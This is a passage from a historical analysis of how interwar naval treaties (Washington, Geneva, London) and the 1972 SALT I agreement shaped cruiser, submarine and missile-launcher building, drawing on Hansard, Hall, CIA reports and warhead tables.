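Britain got better evidence in 1936, when an aviation fuel explosion damaged the *Zara*-class cruiser *Gorizia* and the ship went to Gibraltar for repairs. British staff there could measure the hull in dry dock, and they worked out that the ship was well above the limit. In February 1937 the First Lord, Sir Samuel Hoare, nevertheless told the Commons, according to Hansard, that there was "no warrant" for press claims that other navies' ships outclassed Britain's 8-inch cruisers.

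The limit was probably holding down the size of Italian and Japanese cruisers, since a navy that cheats by a tenth wants a larger ship than the rules permit. For Britain, the limit seems likely to have pushed cruiser size up, because the Admiralty needed many ships for its trade routes and a 10,000-ton cruiser cost more than it wanted to pay for each.

### Whether the limit created the type

In April 1927 Earl Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, told a banquet that the conference's greatest mistake had been to set the cruiser limit at 10,000 tons when it could have set it much lower. The New Zealand Herald's *Disarmament Question* (1927) reported that he thought the decision had made nearly every British cruiser obsolete and imposed a 10,000-ton standard on all future ones.

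A September 1931 article in *Proceedings*, the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute, took the criticism much further. It began with the First World War battles of the Falklands and Jutland, where the old armoured cruiser had proved too slow to catch light cruisers and too weak to face battlecruisers. Navies therefore concentrated on battlecruisers and fast light cruisers with 6-inch guns. The Washington treaty then all but ended the building of battlecruisers and introduced the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns. No navy could do without the new type, but the article argued that European war experience did not justify it.

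According to the article, the treaty cruiser was no better than a light cruiser against merchant ships, except in range. It was worse against destroyers because its 8-inch guns fired more slowly. It could see no further as a scout, and two treaty cruisers could not survive each other's fire for long. Its one special use was hunting light cruisers, many of which were faster. The article concluded that navies wanted the ships because they were the "biggest and most powerful ships allowed in their class and because others have them."

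The writer, who described the treaty cruiser as a product of the limit, also expected it to raise costs across the rest of the fleet. Aircraft carriers would need 8-inch guns or heavier escorts, destroyers would have to be larger and faster, and navies would eventually build a ship to hunt the treaty cruisers.

But this was an opinion, written nearly ten years after the conference by someone who favoured the 6-inch gun. It wrongly dates Britain's County class to before the conference, when in fact Britain laid down the first of them in 1924. It also concedes that designers had begun a race for larger 6-inch cruisers before any treaty, and that American needs were different because the United States lacked bases. Hall suggests that cruisers would have grown anyway, because once navies expected their cruisers to fight other cruisers, each wanted a ship a little stronger than its rivals', as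 they had with battleships. Britain had already taken that step with its *Hawkins* class in 1917.

Earlier American plans support both sides. The United States was interested in a big cruiser with 8-inch guns before the conference met. Navypedia dates the first work on an American 8-inch cruiser to 1919, and Shipscribe, a site that catalogues the navy's design drawings, dates the move to larger cruisers to the same year. But according to History of War's *Pensacola Class Cruisers*, the designs of the early 1920s ranged from 5,000 to 10,000 tons and carried 5-, 6- or 8-inch guns. The navy then chose the largest size and the largest guns.

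Japan also designed its cruisers to the limit. Its designers had already put 8-inch guns on a cruiser declared at about 7,000 tons, and two years after beginning that class they moved to 10,000 tons and ten guns. Japan would have adopted the heavier gun without the treaty, but there is much less evidence that it would have moved to 10,000 tons.

Officers gave mixed reasons for these ships. Price reports that the General Board recommended only 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruisers because it believed the older 6-inch ships could not carry out every cruiser task, from scouting to convoy escort. That was a military argument, made to the Board's own superiors. In 1929 the Board also told the new administration that "up-to-date and smart looking cruisers" helped American trade abroad, and that shipyards needed steady orders to keep their skilled workers. Given how many reasons it offered for the same ship,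 the Navy may have chosen the ship first and looked for reasons afterward.

British officers were more direct about copying. On 24 October 1923 Vice-Admiral Sir Roger Keyes told visitors from the dominions and colonies at a London event that Britain had to replace its small wartime cruisers with a type equivalent to those other powers were building (*Report of the banquet and luncheon*, 1923). Keyes was asking for money in public, so his claim calls for some caution. But the Admiralty usually argued for having many cruisers. In a speech reported in *Naval Evolution*, Earl Beatty pointed to 80,000 miles of trade routes with more than a thousand British merchant ships on them at any moment. Large cruisers made these routes harder to protect because the same money bought fewer ships. The Admiralty probably ordered the largest size anyway because it expected to meet cruisers of that size at sea.

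Cruisers would probably have grown without the treaty, but less evenly. The limit gave all five navies the same figure at the same time, and each could assume, before seeing any foreign design, that the others would build up to it. It also stopped growth at or near 10,000 tons. The first heavy cruisers the United States laid down after the treaties lapsed, the *Baltimore* class, displaced more than 13,000 tons. War had begun in Europe by then, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the limit was holding designers back by the end of the treaty period.

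### The German "pocket battleship"

Germany is an unusually close comparison, because a different treaty set the same tonnage limit for it without the same limit on guns. The Treaty of Versailles (1919) let Germany replace its old battleships, which displaced about 13,000 tons, with armoured ships of no more than 10,000 tons, and set no maximum gun calibre for them. Germany was not a party to the Washington treaty, so the 8-inch limit did not apply either.

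In 1929 the German navy laid down *Deutschland*, which foreign newspapers soon called a pocket battleship. It had six 11-inch guns, a belt of about 3 inches and diesel engines that gave it great range and a speed of about 28 knots. A shell's weight rises roughly with the cube of its calibre, so by Hall's figure for the 8-inch gun an 11-inch shell would weigh about

$$250 \times \left(\frac{11}{8}\right)^3 \approx 650 \text{ pounds}$$

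A treaty cruiser could outrun *Deutschland*, but its shells were less than half as heavy. Most battleships could beat *Deutschland* but were too slow to catch it. Germany, too, declared a displacement of 10,000 tons and exceeded it, by several hundred tons in *Deutschland* and by more in the two sister ships.

The Allies had meant the Versailles limit to leave Germany with little more than coastal defence ships. German designers gave up speed instead of gun power and produced *Deutschland*, a long-range raider. A signatory of the Washington treaty could not have copied the design freely, because any ship with guns above 8 inches counted as a capital ship and fell under the building holiday. The rule on guns therefore explains much of the difference between *Deutschland* and the treaty cruisers, although Germany also had no overseas bases to protect and wanted a different ship.

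The 1931 article in *Proceedings* described *Deutschland* as possibly the only existing answer to the treaty cruiser apart from the battlecruiser, of which it counted seven in the world. France, which had most to fear from the German ship, responded in 1932 by laying down *Dunkerque*, a fast battleship of 26,500 tons with 13-inch guns. The Washington treaty had allowed France to start replacing its old battleships from 1927, but France laid down no new one until *Dunkerque*.

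## The London tonnage ceilings, 1927–1936

The Washington treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and within five years its signatories were arguing about the omission. In December 1926 President Calvin Coolidge left money for three cruisers that Congress had already authorised out of his budget, and Congress put it back. Two months later, members of Congress who wanted a bigger navy tried to authorise ten more. On 10 February 1927 Coolidge invited the other four Washington powers to a conference at Geneva on the smaller classes of warship. Britain and Japan accepted, but France and Italy declined because they would not discuss ships separately from armies and aircraft.

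### Why the Geneva conference failed

The American plan extended the capital-ship ratio of 5:5:3 to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The United States and Britain would each have between 250,000 and 300,000 tons of cruisers, and a navy could divide its total among ships of any size up to the Washington maximum.

According to Hall, the British Admiralty started from the number of ships it wanted, which was 70 cruisers, 25 to accompany the battle fleet and 45 to protect merchant shipping. It expected 12 of the 45 to be refitting or refuelling at any moment, which left about one for every 2,500 miles of trade route. It applied the same method to its rivals, using the merchant shipping each had at sea on 1 April 1926, and decided that the United States needed 47 cruisers and Japan 21. An allowance of 300,000 tons would have covered 70 ships only if they averaged less than 4,300 tons.

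Britain could not afford 70 large cruisers, so its delegates wanted to split cruisers into two classes, a fixed number of 10,000-ton ships and a smaller type carrying 6-inch guns. They argued that under a single tonnage limit, the largest permitted cruiser would become the standard for all new ones. That was roughly what had happened since 1922, but Britain had laid down thirteen 10,000-ton cruisers in those years, and the Americans suspected that it was now trying to restrict the type they needed for the Pacific.

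On 5 July Admiral Hilary Jones, the senior American naval delegate, said he would not discuss more than 400,000 tons of cruisers and that the United States must be free to have 25 of the largest size. The next day the British announced their figure of 70 cruisers. The American Secretary of State, Frank Kellogg, had not known about the demand for 25, since the navy's current plan was for 18. He told the British ambassador that accepting Britain's tonnage would make his government a "laughing stock".

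Britain's last offer was 590,000 tons for cruisers, destroyers and submarines together. The Americans calculated that at least 426,000 tons of this would be cruisers. The British Empire had about 381,000 tons of cruisers built and building, so the agreement would have let the world's largest cruiser fleet grow, with a headroom ratio of about 1.1. The conference broke up on 4 August without a treaty.

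Hall blames poor preparation. Each naval staff had worked out its needs without asking what the other could accept, and the civilian delegates were too junior, or too unsure of their governments' support, to overrule the admirals. Britain also wanted many cheap ships, while the United States wanted fewer, more powerful ones from the same tonnage. Hall judges that by 1929 the two countries were on the brink of a race that would have taken both cruiser fleets well above the limits they accepted in 1930.

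### The 1930 totals

President Herbert Hoover and British Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald both took office in 1929 and settled much of the dispute before the next conference opened in London in January 1930. Britain reduced its claim from 70 cruisers to 50. The delegates signed the London Naval Treaty on 22 April.

The London ceilings separated the two kinds of cruiser by gun size alone. In NavWeaps' text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, a heavy cruiser has a gun larger than 6.1 inches and a light cruiser does not, and either may displace up to 10,000 tons. The table gives each navy's tonnage limit for 31 December 1936.

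| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| All cruisers | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The treaty set unequal cruiser totals for Britain and the United States, but it allowed the Americans to exchange each of their last three heavy cruisers for 15,166 tons of light ones. Exchanging all three would give them 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers and 188,998 of light, a total within two tons of Britain's. The negotiators in effect valued a 10,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns at about one and a half times its weight in ships with 6-inch guns.

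Japan's navy still wanted 70 per cent of the American heavy-cruiser tonnage, but the treaty allowed it only 60 per cent. To soften the terms, the United States agreed not to complete its last three heavy cruisers before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively, so for most of the treaty's life Japan would have 108,400 tons to the American 150,000, or 72 per cent.

France and Italy signed the treaty but accepted none of these totals, because France refused to concede equality to Italy. Britain secured a draft agreement between them early in 1931, but it collapsed within two months. The other three powers therefore kept an "escalator clause", which let a party raise its own totals if it thought an outsider's new ships threatened its security. The other two could then raise theirs in proportion. France kept more than 80,000 tons of submarines throughout the 1930s, well above the British limit, but Britain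 did not use the clause over them because it feared upsetting the agreement with Japan and the United States.

### The Commons exchange of 16 April 1930

Six days before the signing, Joseph Kenworthy, a Labour MP and former naval officer, asked the First Lord of the Admiralty, A. V. Alexander, for the tonnage of each navy's completed cruisers, excluding ships twenty or more years old. Hansard (1930) records the answer as 327,111 tons for the British Empire, 90,500 for the United States and 166,815 for Japan. Kenworthy then pointed out that all three fleets would grow under the treaty, the American one "very substantially".

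Alexander called this "the most unfair construction" of the result. He said Kenworthy had ignored the ships being built, the programmes already planned, and the size the fleets would have reached by 1936 if those programmes had continued.

The headroom ratio depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The second row of ratios in the table below adds the cruisers each country was building or had funded, at nominal tonnage: four heavy cruisers for Britain (about 36,800 tons), four for Japan (40,000 tons) and thirteen for the United States (130,000 tons).

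| | British Empire | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built, April 1930 (tons) | 327,111 | 90,500 | 166,815 |
| London cruiser total (tons) | 339,000 | 323,500 | 208,850 |
| Ceiling ÷ built | 1.04 | 3.57 | 1.25 |
| Ceiling ÷ built, building and funded | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.01 |

By Kenworthy's figures, the Americans could more than triple their cruiser tonnage. Counting ships on order, they could increase it by a little under half, Japan was almost exactly at its limit, and Britain had to shed some old cruisers.

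The American ratio falls further if the baseline includes ships that Congress had authorised but not funded. Congress had authorised 23 heavy cruisers in 1924 and 1929. With the ten older light cruisers, they would have totalled about 300,500 tons, which makes the ratio 1.08. For heavy cruisers alone, the limit of 18 was a cut of five from the number authorised. But Congress had been slow to fund its earlier cruisers, and it might never have funded all 23.

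Alexander also cited Hoover's announcement that the treaty would save the United States £200 million. Hoover had calculated his figure, a billion dollars, by comparing the cost of the programme under the treaty with the presumed cost of matching Britain at the levels discussed in Geneva in 1927. He was therefore measuring the saving against a fleet that Congress had never voted for and that the American delegates at Geneva had rejected as too large.

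For Britain even the ratio of 1.04 overstated the room to build, because a separate limit on replacement cruisers restricted new building more tightly than the cruiser total did. Many British cruisers dated from the First World War and would soon be old enough to replace under the treaty. But Britain had agreed to complete no more than 91,000 tons of replacements by the end of 1936, apart from ships already under construction.

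### Large hulls with 6-inch guns

The London totals gave designers a reason to build small that the Washington treaty had not, because the tons a navy saved on one light cruiser could now go toward another. Britain built the *Arethusa* class, at about 5,200 tons each, to get more ships out of its 91,000 tons.

Japan's twelve heavy cruisers used up its allowance for that class, so in 1931 it laid down *Mogami* as a large light cruiser. *Mogami* had fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest calibre permitted for a light cruiser, and a declared displacement of 8,500 tons, which the finished ship exceeded. Its designers left room for heavier turrets. After the treaties lapsed, the navy replaced the fifteen guns with ten 8-inch guns on *Mogami* and its three sister ships, which made them heavy cruisers.

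The United States had about 73,000 tons of its light-cruiser allowance left after counting its ten older ships. That was enough for twelve cruisers of 6,000 tons or seven of 10,000, and the navy began seven of nearly 10,000 tons in 1934 and 1935. These were the *Brooklyn* class, with fifteen 6-inch guns each. The smaller gun was less of a handicap than the treaty's exchange rate implied, because it fired faster. Suppose a 6-inch gun fires eight 100-pound shells a minute and an 8-inch gun three 250-pound shells. Then a *Brooklyn* and a heavy cruiser with nine 8-inch guns could fire, per minute,

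$$15 \times 8 \times 100 = 12{,}000 \text{ pounds} \qquad \text{and} \qquad 9 \times 3 \times 250 = 6{,}750 \text{ pounds}$$

The 8-inch shell still went further and pierced thicker armour, so the heavy cruiser kept an advantage at long range.

Britain's response to the *Brooklyn* class is one of the best-documented cases of one navy copying another's use of a limit. In September 1933 the Admiralty's Director of Plans, Rear Admiral Roger Bellairs, wrote that the new American type would overshadow Japan's 8,500-ton cruisers, that Japan would have to reply, and that Britain would then have to follow. The Cabinet asked the Americans to make the ships smaller, and they refused. Britain then put two *Southampton*-class cruisers of 8,900 tons, with twelve 6-inch guns, into its programme. Hall found this sequence in internal government papers. The Admiralty had argued for smaller cruisers for six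 years, so it had no obvious motive to invent a reason for large ones.

Both the treaty and older preferences influenced the size of these ships. The United States already wanted long range and large hulls before 1930, and once more 8-inch cruisers were banned, a large 6-inch cruiser was the nearest substitute. Japan's choice of gun is harder to explain without the treaty, since its navy went back to 8-inch guns once it was free to.

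### Ships just outside the definitions

Designers closely studied the rules about which ships counted toward treaty totals. Article 8 of the London treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less. Japan had a limit of 105,500 tons for destroyers and wanted more, so it designed torpedo boats of about 535 tons. Each carried three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes. Japan's largest destroyers carried twice as many guns but weighed more than three times as much.

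The boats were unstable because they carried so much weight high up on such a small hull. On 12 March 1934 *Tomozuru*, which had been in service for less than three weeks, capsized in a storm off Sasebo, and about 100 of the 113 men on board died. The navy then checked the stability of its other recent ships and rebuilt several of them.

The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count against Japan's 81,000-ton carrier limit. Japan laid down one such ship, *Ryūjō*, in 1929, with a planned displacement of about 8,000 tons. While it was under construction, the London negotiators closed the loophole by changing the definition to cover any carrier "whatever its displacement". The Japanese navy also decided that the ship should carry twice as many aircraft and added a second hangar on top of the first. The finished ship displaced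 more than 10,000 tons and was top-heavy, and Japan built no more carriers to that plan.

The United States used the same article without any such trouble. It exempted ships of up to 2,000 tons that had no torpedoes, no more than four guns above 3 inches, none above 6.1 inches, and a top speed of no more than 20 knots. The American gunboat *Erie*, begun in 1934, displaced 2,000 tons, carried four 6-inch guns, and had a top speed of 20 knots.

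*Tomozuru* is strong evidence that the 600-ton exemption shaped ship design, because a navy that only wanted a useful small warship would have made it heavier. Japan's next class of torpedo boats was considerably larger, although the navy still declared the ships at just under 600 tons each. But the exempt ships were few and small, and added little to the strength of any fleet.

### Allowances that stayed unfilled

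Hall found that for the first four years Britain and the United States kept their cruisers, destroyers and submarines almost exactly at pre-treaty levels, considerably below what the treaty allowed. Kenworthy had expected the fleets to grow to their limits. Only Japan was at or near its limit in each of these classes in 1930, and it stayed there. By the end of 1933 Japan was 600 tons short of its limit and the United States 157,280 tons short.

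The country with the most room under its ceiling built the least, and the country with almost none used all its allowed tonnage, which is the opposite of what the ratios in the table above would have suggested.

Hall gives several reasons for British and American restraint. Neither government expected a war soon, and a ship built in 1930 would be old by the time one came, so it seemed better to keep the tonnage in reserve and build modern ships when the outlook worsened. Both governments expected the next conference to lower the limits, and the British Treasury used each approaching conference as an argument against new orders. Cuts were also useful as gestures before negotiations. Finally, the Depression had left both governments short of money.

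A formal basis for this caution in British planning was the "Ten-Year Rule", the assumption that the country would not fight a major war for ten years. The Treasury defended the rule as a way to relieve the armed forces of preparing for remote dangers. The Cabinet dropped it in March 1932, after Japan seized Manchuria, but the next budget still cut military spending to its lowest level between the wars.

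Japan had different reasons to build. It saw threats from China and the Soviet Union as well as the United States, and its shipyards were too small to expand the fleet quickly in an emergency. Domestic politics probably mattered more. The chief of the naval staff, Admiral Katō Kanji, opposed the London treaty and resigned over it in June 1930. To get the treaty ratified, the civilian government promised the navy more money, including for aviation, better equipment and training, which the treaty did not limit. It fulfilled part of this promise through a building programme in 1931, and another programme followed in 1934. Both were designed to produce as many ships as possible while appearing to comply, with many scheduled for completion in 1937, just after the limits expired.

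The treaty contributed to Japan's building mainly through what the government gave its navy in return for accepting it. The ceiling, set at Japan's existing strength, left almost no room for more ships in the limited classes, but it gave the navy a grievance and grounds to demand compensation.

### Treaty strength becomes American policy

Some American senators wanted to treat the totals as a target from the beginning. During the ratification debate in July 1930, David Walsh of Massachusetts proposed that the Senate declare its support for substantially completing, by the end of 1936, all the heavy cruisers, carriers, destroyers and submarines that the treaty permitted. The Senate voted this down. Walsh (1944), in *The Decline and Renaissance of the Navy, 1922-1944*, adds that the treaty's supporters promised on the Senate floor to help build the navy up to treaty strength. In 1932 the Senate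 passed a bill for that purpose by 44 votes to 21, but the House did not act on it.

This changed on 7 March 1933, days after Franklin Roosevelt took office, when his Secretary of the Navy, Claude Swanson, announced that the government would build up to the treaty limits. Roosevelt saw shipbuilding as a way both to create jobs and to be able to resist aggression abroad. In June he put $238 million of public-works money into new warships.

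Congress then wrote the limits into law with the Vinson-Trammell Act of 27 March 1934, formally *An Act To establish the composition of the United States Navy*. The Act set the size of the navy, in the classes covered by the Washington and London treaties, "at the limit prescribed by those treaties". It authorised 99,200 tons of destroyers and 35,530 tons of submarines to replace ships past the treaty's age limit. Such exact figures suggest that the drafters subtracted the tonnage of the navy's modern ships from the treaty totals of 150,000 and 52,700 tons. Congress also told the President to buy naval aircraft "in numbers commensurate with a treaty navy", although no treaty limited aircraft.

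Roosevelt played down the Act in his *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill* (1934). He said it did not pay for a single ship, and that Congress had merely approved building the navy "up to and not beyond" its treaty strength. He also hoped that the conference due in 1935 would agree on further reductions. But he had reasons to be reassuring, since many voters still wanted disarmament and a navy at the treaty limit would strengthen his position in the negotiations.

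A law that fixes a navy's size at a treaty limit is very direct evidence that the limit became a building target. But the limit was the same in 1930 and 1932, when Congress declined to build up to it. Unemployment, Japan's conquest of Manchuria and a president who liked ships explain why Americans started building in 1933. The treaty helps explain how much they planned to build and in which classes. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) argues that the limits helped navies by giving them a strength target to put to their governments, which spared them the worst of the cuts that armies and air forces suffered in the Depression. That argument fits the United States much better after 1933 than in the three years before.

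Looking back in 1944, Walsh thought the Act had produced little real expansion because most of the new ships replaced old ones. He had campaigned for a larger navy all along, so he had reason to stress its weakness, but he was right about destroyers and submarines. Although the American fleet had a high headroom ratio on paper, much of the money spent on it went to replacing old ships rather than enlarging it.

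The announcements mattered more in Tokyo than these distinctions did. In September 1933 the Japanese government said that the American programme had "stimulated Japan to accelerate her own naval construction". In December it announced 22 more ships, again to reach the London limits. Japanese critics of the treaty also used the American programme to argue for leaving it, arguing that a fleet strong enough to defend the Philippines would be strong enough to attack Japan.

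### The end of the totals

Britain made its last agreement on fleet size in June 1935, with Germany. It allowed Germany a fleet up to 35 per cent of the size of Britain's, with a higher share for submarines, and required it to observe the qualitative limits of the Washington and London treaties. By then Germany had broken the Treaty of Versailles by laying down submarines and, according to Naval Gazing, the battleship *Gneisenau*.

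The new limit allowed Germany about three times the capital-ship tonnage that Versailles had. Versailles had allowed six armoured ships of 10,000 tons, or 60,000 tons in all, while 35 per cent of Britain's 525,000 tons of capital ships was 183,750 tons. The same share of Britain's heavy-cruiser total was 51,380 tons, enough for five ships of 10,000 tons, the number Germany eventually claimed.

Hall describes the 35 per cent limit as a target size the British knew about and did not fear. Without it, he argues, Britain might have overestimated the German navy and spent money it needed for aircraft on battleships. He also judges that the naval agreements of the later 1930s did not change what their signatories did. Both can be true, because British planners could benefit from a believable upper figure even if Germany had never intended to build more than that in the time available. Germany was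 still short of 35 per cent in most classes of surface ship when Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

Japan had by then left the system. Officers who opposed the limits had forced the treaty's supporters into early retirement during 1933. One senior admiral told the American naval attaché that Japan would demand parity at the next conference, adding, "If our demand is rejected, we shall return home." In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that ended the Washington treaty. At the London conference a year later, it asked for the same upper limit for all the main navies. The British and Americans refused, and in January 1936 the Japanese delegates walked out.

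In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that dropped the limits on total tonnage. It kept limits on the size and guns of individual ships and required each country to announce its building plans in advance, with exceptions that Hall calls "loopholes big enough to steam a battleship through". Having learned from the 10,000-ton cruiser, the negotiators lowered the maximum for new cruisers to 8,000 tons and 6.1-inch guns. They also banned capital ships under 17,500 tons, so that nobody could build a ship slightly over the cruiser limit and call it a capital ship. Britain designed its next large cruisers, the *Fiji* class, to 8,000 tons and gave them twelve 6-inch guns, as many as the larger *Southampton* class carried.

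The last tonnage totals expired on 31 December 1936, but American law continued to limit the navy to treaty strength for more than sixteen months. In May 1938, the year after Japan began its full-scale invasion of China, Congress raised the limit for combat ships by about 23 per cent. According to Walsh, 28 senators and 100 members of the House voted against the increase.

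## SALT I: launchers frozen, warheads free, 1969–1974

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on ceilings for their long-range missiles. The US Air Force had reached 1,000 Minuteman missiles in April 1967. When the SALT negotiations opened in November 1969, Washington had essentially frozen its numbers of missiles, submarines and bombers, while Moscow was rapidly adding intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on land and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) at sea, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press). But the Americans were about to put several warheads on each missile.

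President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences and had no end date. The Interim Agreement limited offensive missiles for five years while negotiators worked on a fuller agreement.

### Why they counted launchers

A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that a missile is fired from. The two governments counted launchers because they could see them. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory, so the agreement relied on "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately hide things from them. A silo takes a long time to dig and stays where it is. A missile submarine sits in the open for months while the shipyard fits it out. But spare missiles can be kept in a warehouse,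 and warheads are even harder to count. Even in the 1990s, Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces 1945-1996*, could not establish how many warheads Soviet missiles had carried. They noted that American intelligence couldn't either, so they assumed a full load.

Because each side relied on photographs to check the other's compliance, a side that scrapped a silo had to leave the hole open for six months before filling it in. After 1973 the Soviets complained about shelters that the Americans had put over Minuteman silos to keep off rain and snow during rebuilding, and dropped the complaint once the Americans had halved the shelters' size. Mobile ICBMs were a harder problem because they could be moved between photographs. The Americans wanted to ban them. The Soviets answered that neither side had any, so a freeze should not apply, and the agreement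 left them out.

### The freeze and the exchange rule

Neither side could start building another fixed land-based ICBM launcher after 1 July 1972, though each could finish those under construction. The rule for submarines was looser. Each side had a starting level and a higher ceiling, and could exceed the starting level only by scrapping an equal number of old launchers, either for ICBMs of types deployed before 1964 or on older submarines. The numbers in this table come from Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union* (2021), which reprints the agreement with an official commentary. The ratios and totals are calculated from those numbers.

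| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, built and under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |
| Submarine ceiling ÷ starting level | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| Old launchers to scrap to reach the ceiling | 54 | 210 |
| All missile launchers, before and after the exchange | 1,710 | 2,358 |

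The submarine ceilings left room to build, but the exchange rule kept the overall total fixed because each extra tube at sea required giving up a launcher elsewhere.

The negotiators seem to have set the odd-looking submarine ceilings by counting the obsolete missiles each side could trade in. The United States had 54 Titan II missiles, all deployed in 1963, and adding those to its 656 submarine launchers gives its ceiling of 710. The Soviet Union had 209 launchers for its two oldest ICBM types, the SS-7 and SS-8, one short of the 210 it needed to reach its own ceiling. Most of these Soviet missiles stood at unprotected surface sites, where a nearby nuclear explosion would have wrecked them.

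The Soviet starting level may have been generous. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), prepared in the office of Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, put the Soviet submarine force, including boats under construction, at about the size of the American one, which was nearer 656 tubes than 740. In February 1975, nearly three years after the signing, the CIA's *Status of Soviet Strategic Offensive Forces* (1975) counted only about 700 finished tubes covered by the agreement, with well over 200 more under construction. The Soviet navy could therefore build for three years before it had to give anything up.

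There was also a qualitative limit, a weak one. Neither side could turn a launcher for a "light" ICBM into one for a "heavy" ICBM, but the Soviets would not agree on a definition of heavy, and the Americans could only announce their own. The agreement also barred any significant increase in the size of a silo, which the delegations took to mean no more than 10 to 15 per cent of its present dimensions. That sounds tight until one works out the volume. A silo 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper holds

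$$1.15^3 \approx 1.52$$

times as much, and a designer can gain more by leaving a smaller gap between the missile and the wall. In 1974 the Soviet Union began replacing its light SS-11 with the SS-19, which, according to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979), was more than 60 per cent larger in volume. It carried six warheads.

### The Soviet Union fills its submarine allowance

Under the exchange rule, once a replacement submarine began sea trials, its owner had to start dismantling as many old launchers as the submarine carried and finish within four months. The United States checked this site by site with satellites.

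The Soviets were due to finish dismantling 51 launchers by about 1 March 1976 but had finished only eight. They admitted the delay in April and reported all 51 dismantled on 1 June. By that October, according to the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction* (1976), new submarines required them to have 123 old launchers dismantled or being dismantled, and photographs showed work at sites with 108. Since they had to dismantle old launchers only for submarine tubes beyond the first 740, this implies about 863 tubes at sea or on trials.

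The Soviet Union reached the ceiling two years later. According to figures the two governments exchanged when they signed the next treaty, SALT II, it had exactly 950 submarine launchers on 1 November 1978 (Federation of American Scientists [FAS], 1979). It also had 1,398 ICBM launchers, which is its earlier 1,618 minus 209 old launchers and 11 silos that the Americans had counted in 1972 but later judged were probably command posts.

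There is some evidence that the ceiling was limiting the Soviet fleet. In June 1979 the total was still 950 tubes, but the number for MIRVed missiles had risen since November from 128 to 144, enough for one more submarine. The Soviets seem to have been adding new submarines and removing old tubes to make room. The five-year agreement had expired in October 1977, but both sides were still following it voluntarily. Time's *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics* (1978) reported that some Pentagon analysts counted 64 Soviet missile submarines, two over the limit, while others left out the two that had not yet gone on patrol. A naval intelligence officer told the magazine that the Soviets were "pushing right out to the edges."

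Kissinger's office expected that without a limit the Soviet fleet would reach 80 to 85 modern submarines and more than 1,000 missiles within five years, assuming Soviet yards kept building eight or nine boats a year. The forecast was part of a brief for selling the agreement to Congress, so his office had reason to estimate high. Between early 1975 and early 1978 the fleet grew from 44 finished boats to about 64, or between six and seven a year. The limit may have slowed the yards, or the newer, larger submarines may have taken longer to build. The building programme was well under way before 1972, and the most I would conclude from these figures is that the ceiling probably stopped it somewhat early.

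### The United States leaves its allowance alone

The United States did not use its allowance. In June 1979 it still had 656 submarine launchers and 1,054 ICBM launchers, the same as in 1972, and the Air Force kept its Titans until the 1980s.

The United States had no new submarines to fill its allowance. Its next missile submarine, later named Trident, could not be ready before 1978 or 1979 even with the fastest possible programme, and the agreement ran out in 1977. The extra room was also small, at 54 launchers, and three more submarines with 16 tubes each would have used only 48 of them. The Soviet Union also had room under its ceiling, and its shipyards were already building submarines to fill it.

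Notes from Kissinger's office advised officials to tell Congress that the agreements affected no American offensive programme and were "tailored to our strategic position and our force structure." This is unusually direct evidence that existing plans determined the ceiling. The Senate was less content with the unequal numbers, and an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson called for equal ones in any later treaty.

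### Three warheads, then ten

The first Minuteman III went on alert in North Dakota in August 1970, and the submarine *James Madison* first sailed with Poseidon missiles in March 1971. Minuteman III carried up to three independently aimed warheads and, according to the Naval Submarine League, Poseidon could carry ten. Both missiles went into existing launchers.

By July 1975 the Air Force had replaced 550 single-warhead Minuteman missiles. With the remaining 450 Minuteman IIs and the 54 Titans, the warheads on land came to

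$$550 \times 3 + 450 + 54 = 2{,}154$$

on 1,054 launchers. At sea the navy converted 31 of its 41 submarines, or 496 tubes. The other 160 tubes held Polaris missiles, which count here as one warhead each because even the version with three could not aim them separately:

$$496 \times 10 + 160 = 5{,}120$$

The number of separately aimed warheads on the 1,710 American launchers more than quadrupled, from 1,710 to about 7,270, without any new silos or submarines.

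The next table gives estimates of the actual stocks at the end of each year. The American rows come from Historical Statistics of the United States and the Soviet row from Norris and Cochran.

| Strategic warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, ICBMs | 1,306 | 2,251 | 2,251 |
| United States, submarine missiles | 1,630 | 4,771 | 5,309 |
| United States, bombers | 6,465 | 6,911 | 6,239 |
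| United States, total | 9,401 | 13,933 | 13,799 |
| Soviet Union, total | 2,327 | 3,565 | 7,488 |

The two countries' totals are not strictly comparable because the American figures count stockpiled warheads, including many bombs, while the Soviet figures estimate what the missiles and bombers in service could carry. The Pentagon's published figures for 1 January 1981 were 9,000 American and 7,000 Soviet warheads, which Norris and Cochran think are too low. The timing is still clear enough, as American missile warheads more than doubled between 1970 and 1975 and then levelled off, and the Soviet total doubled over the next five years.

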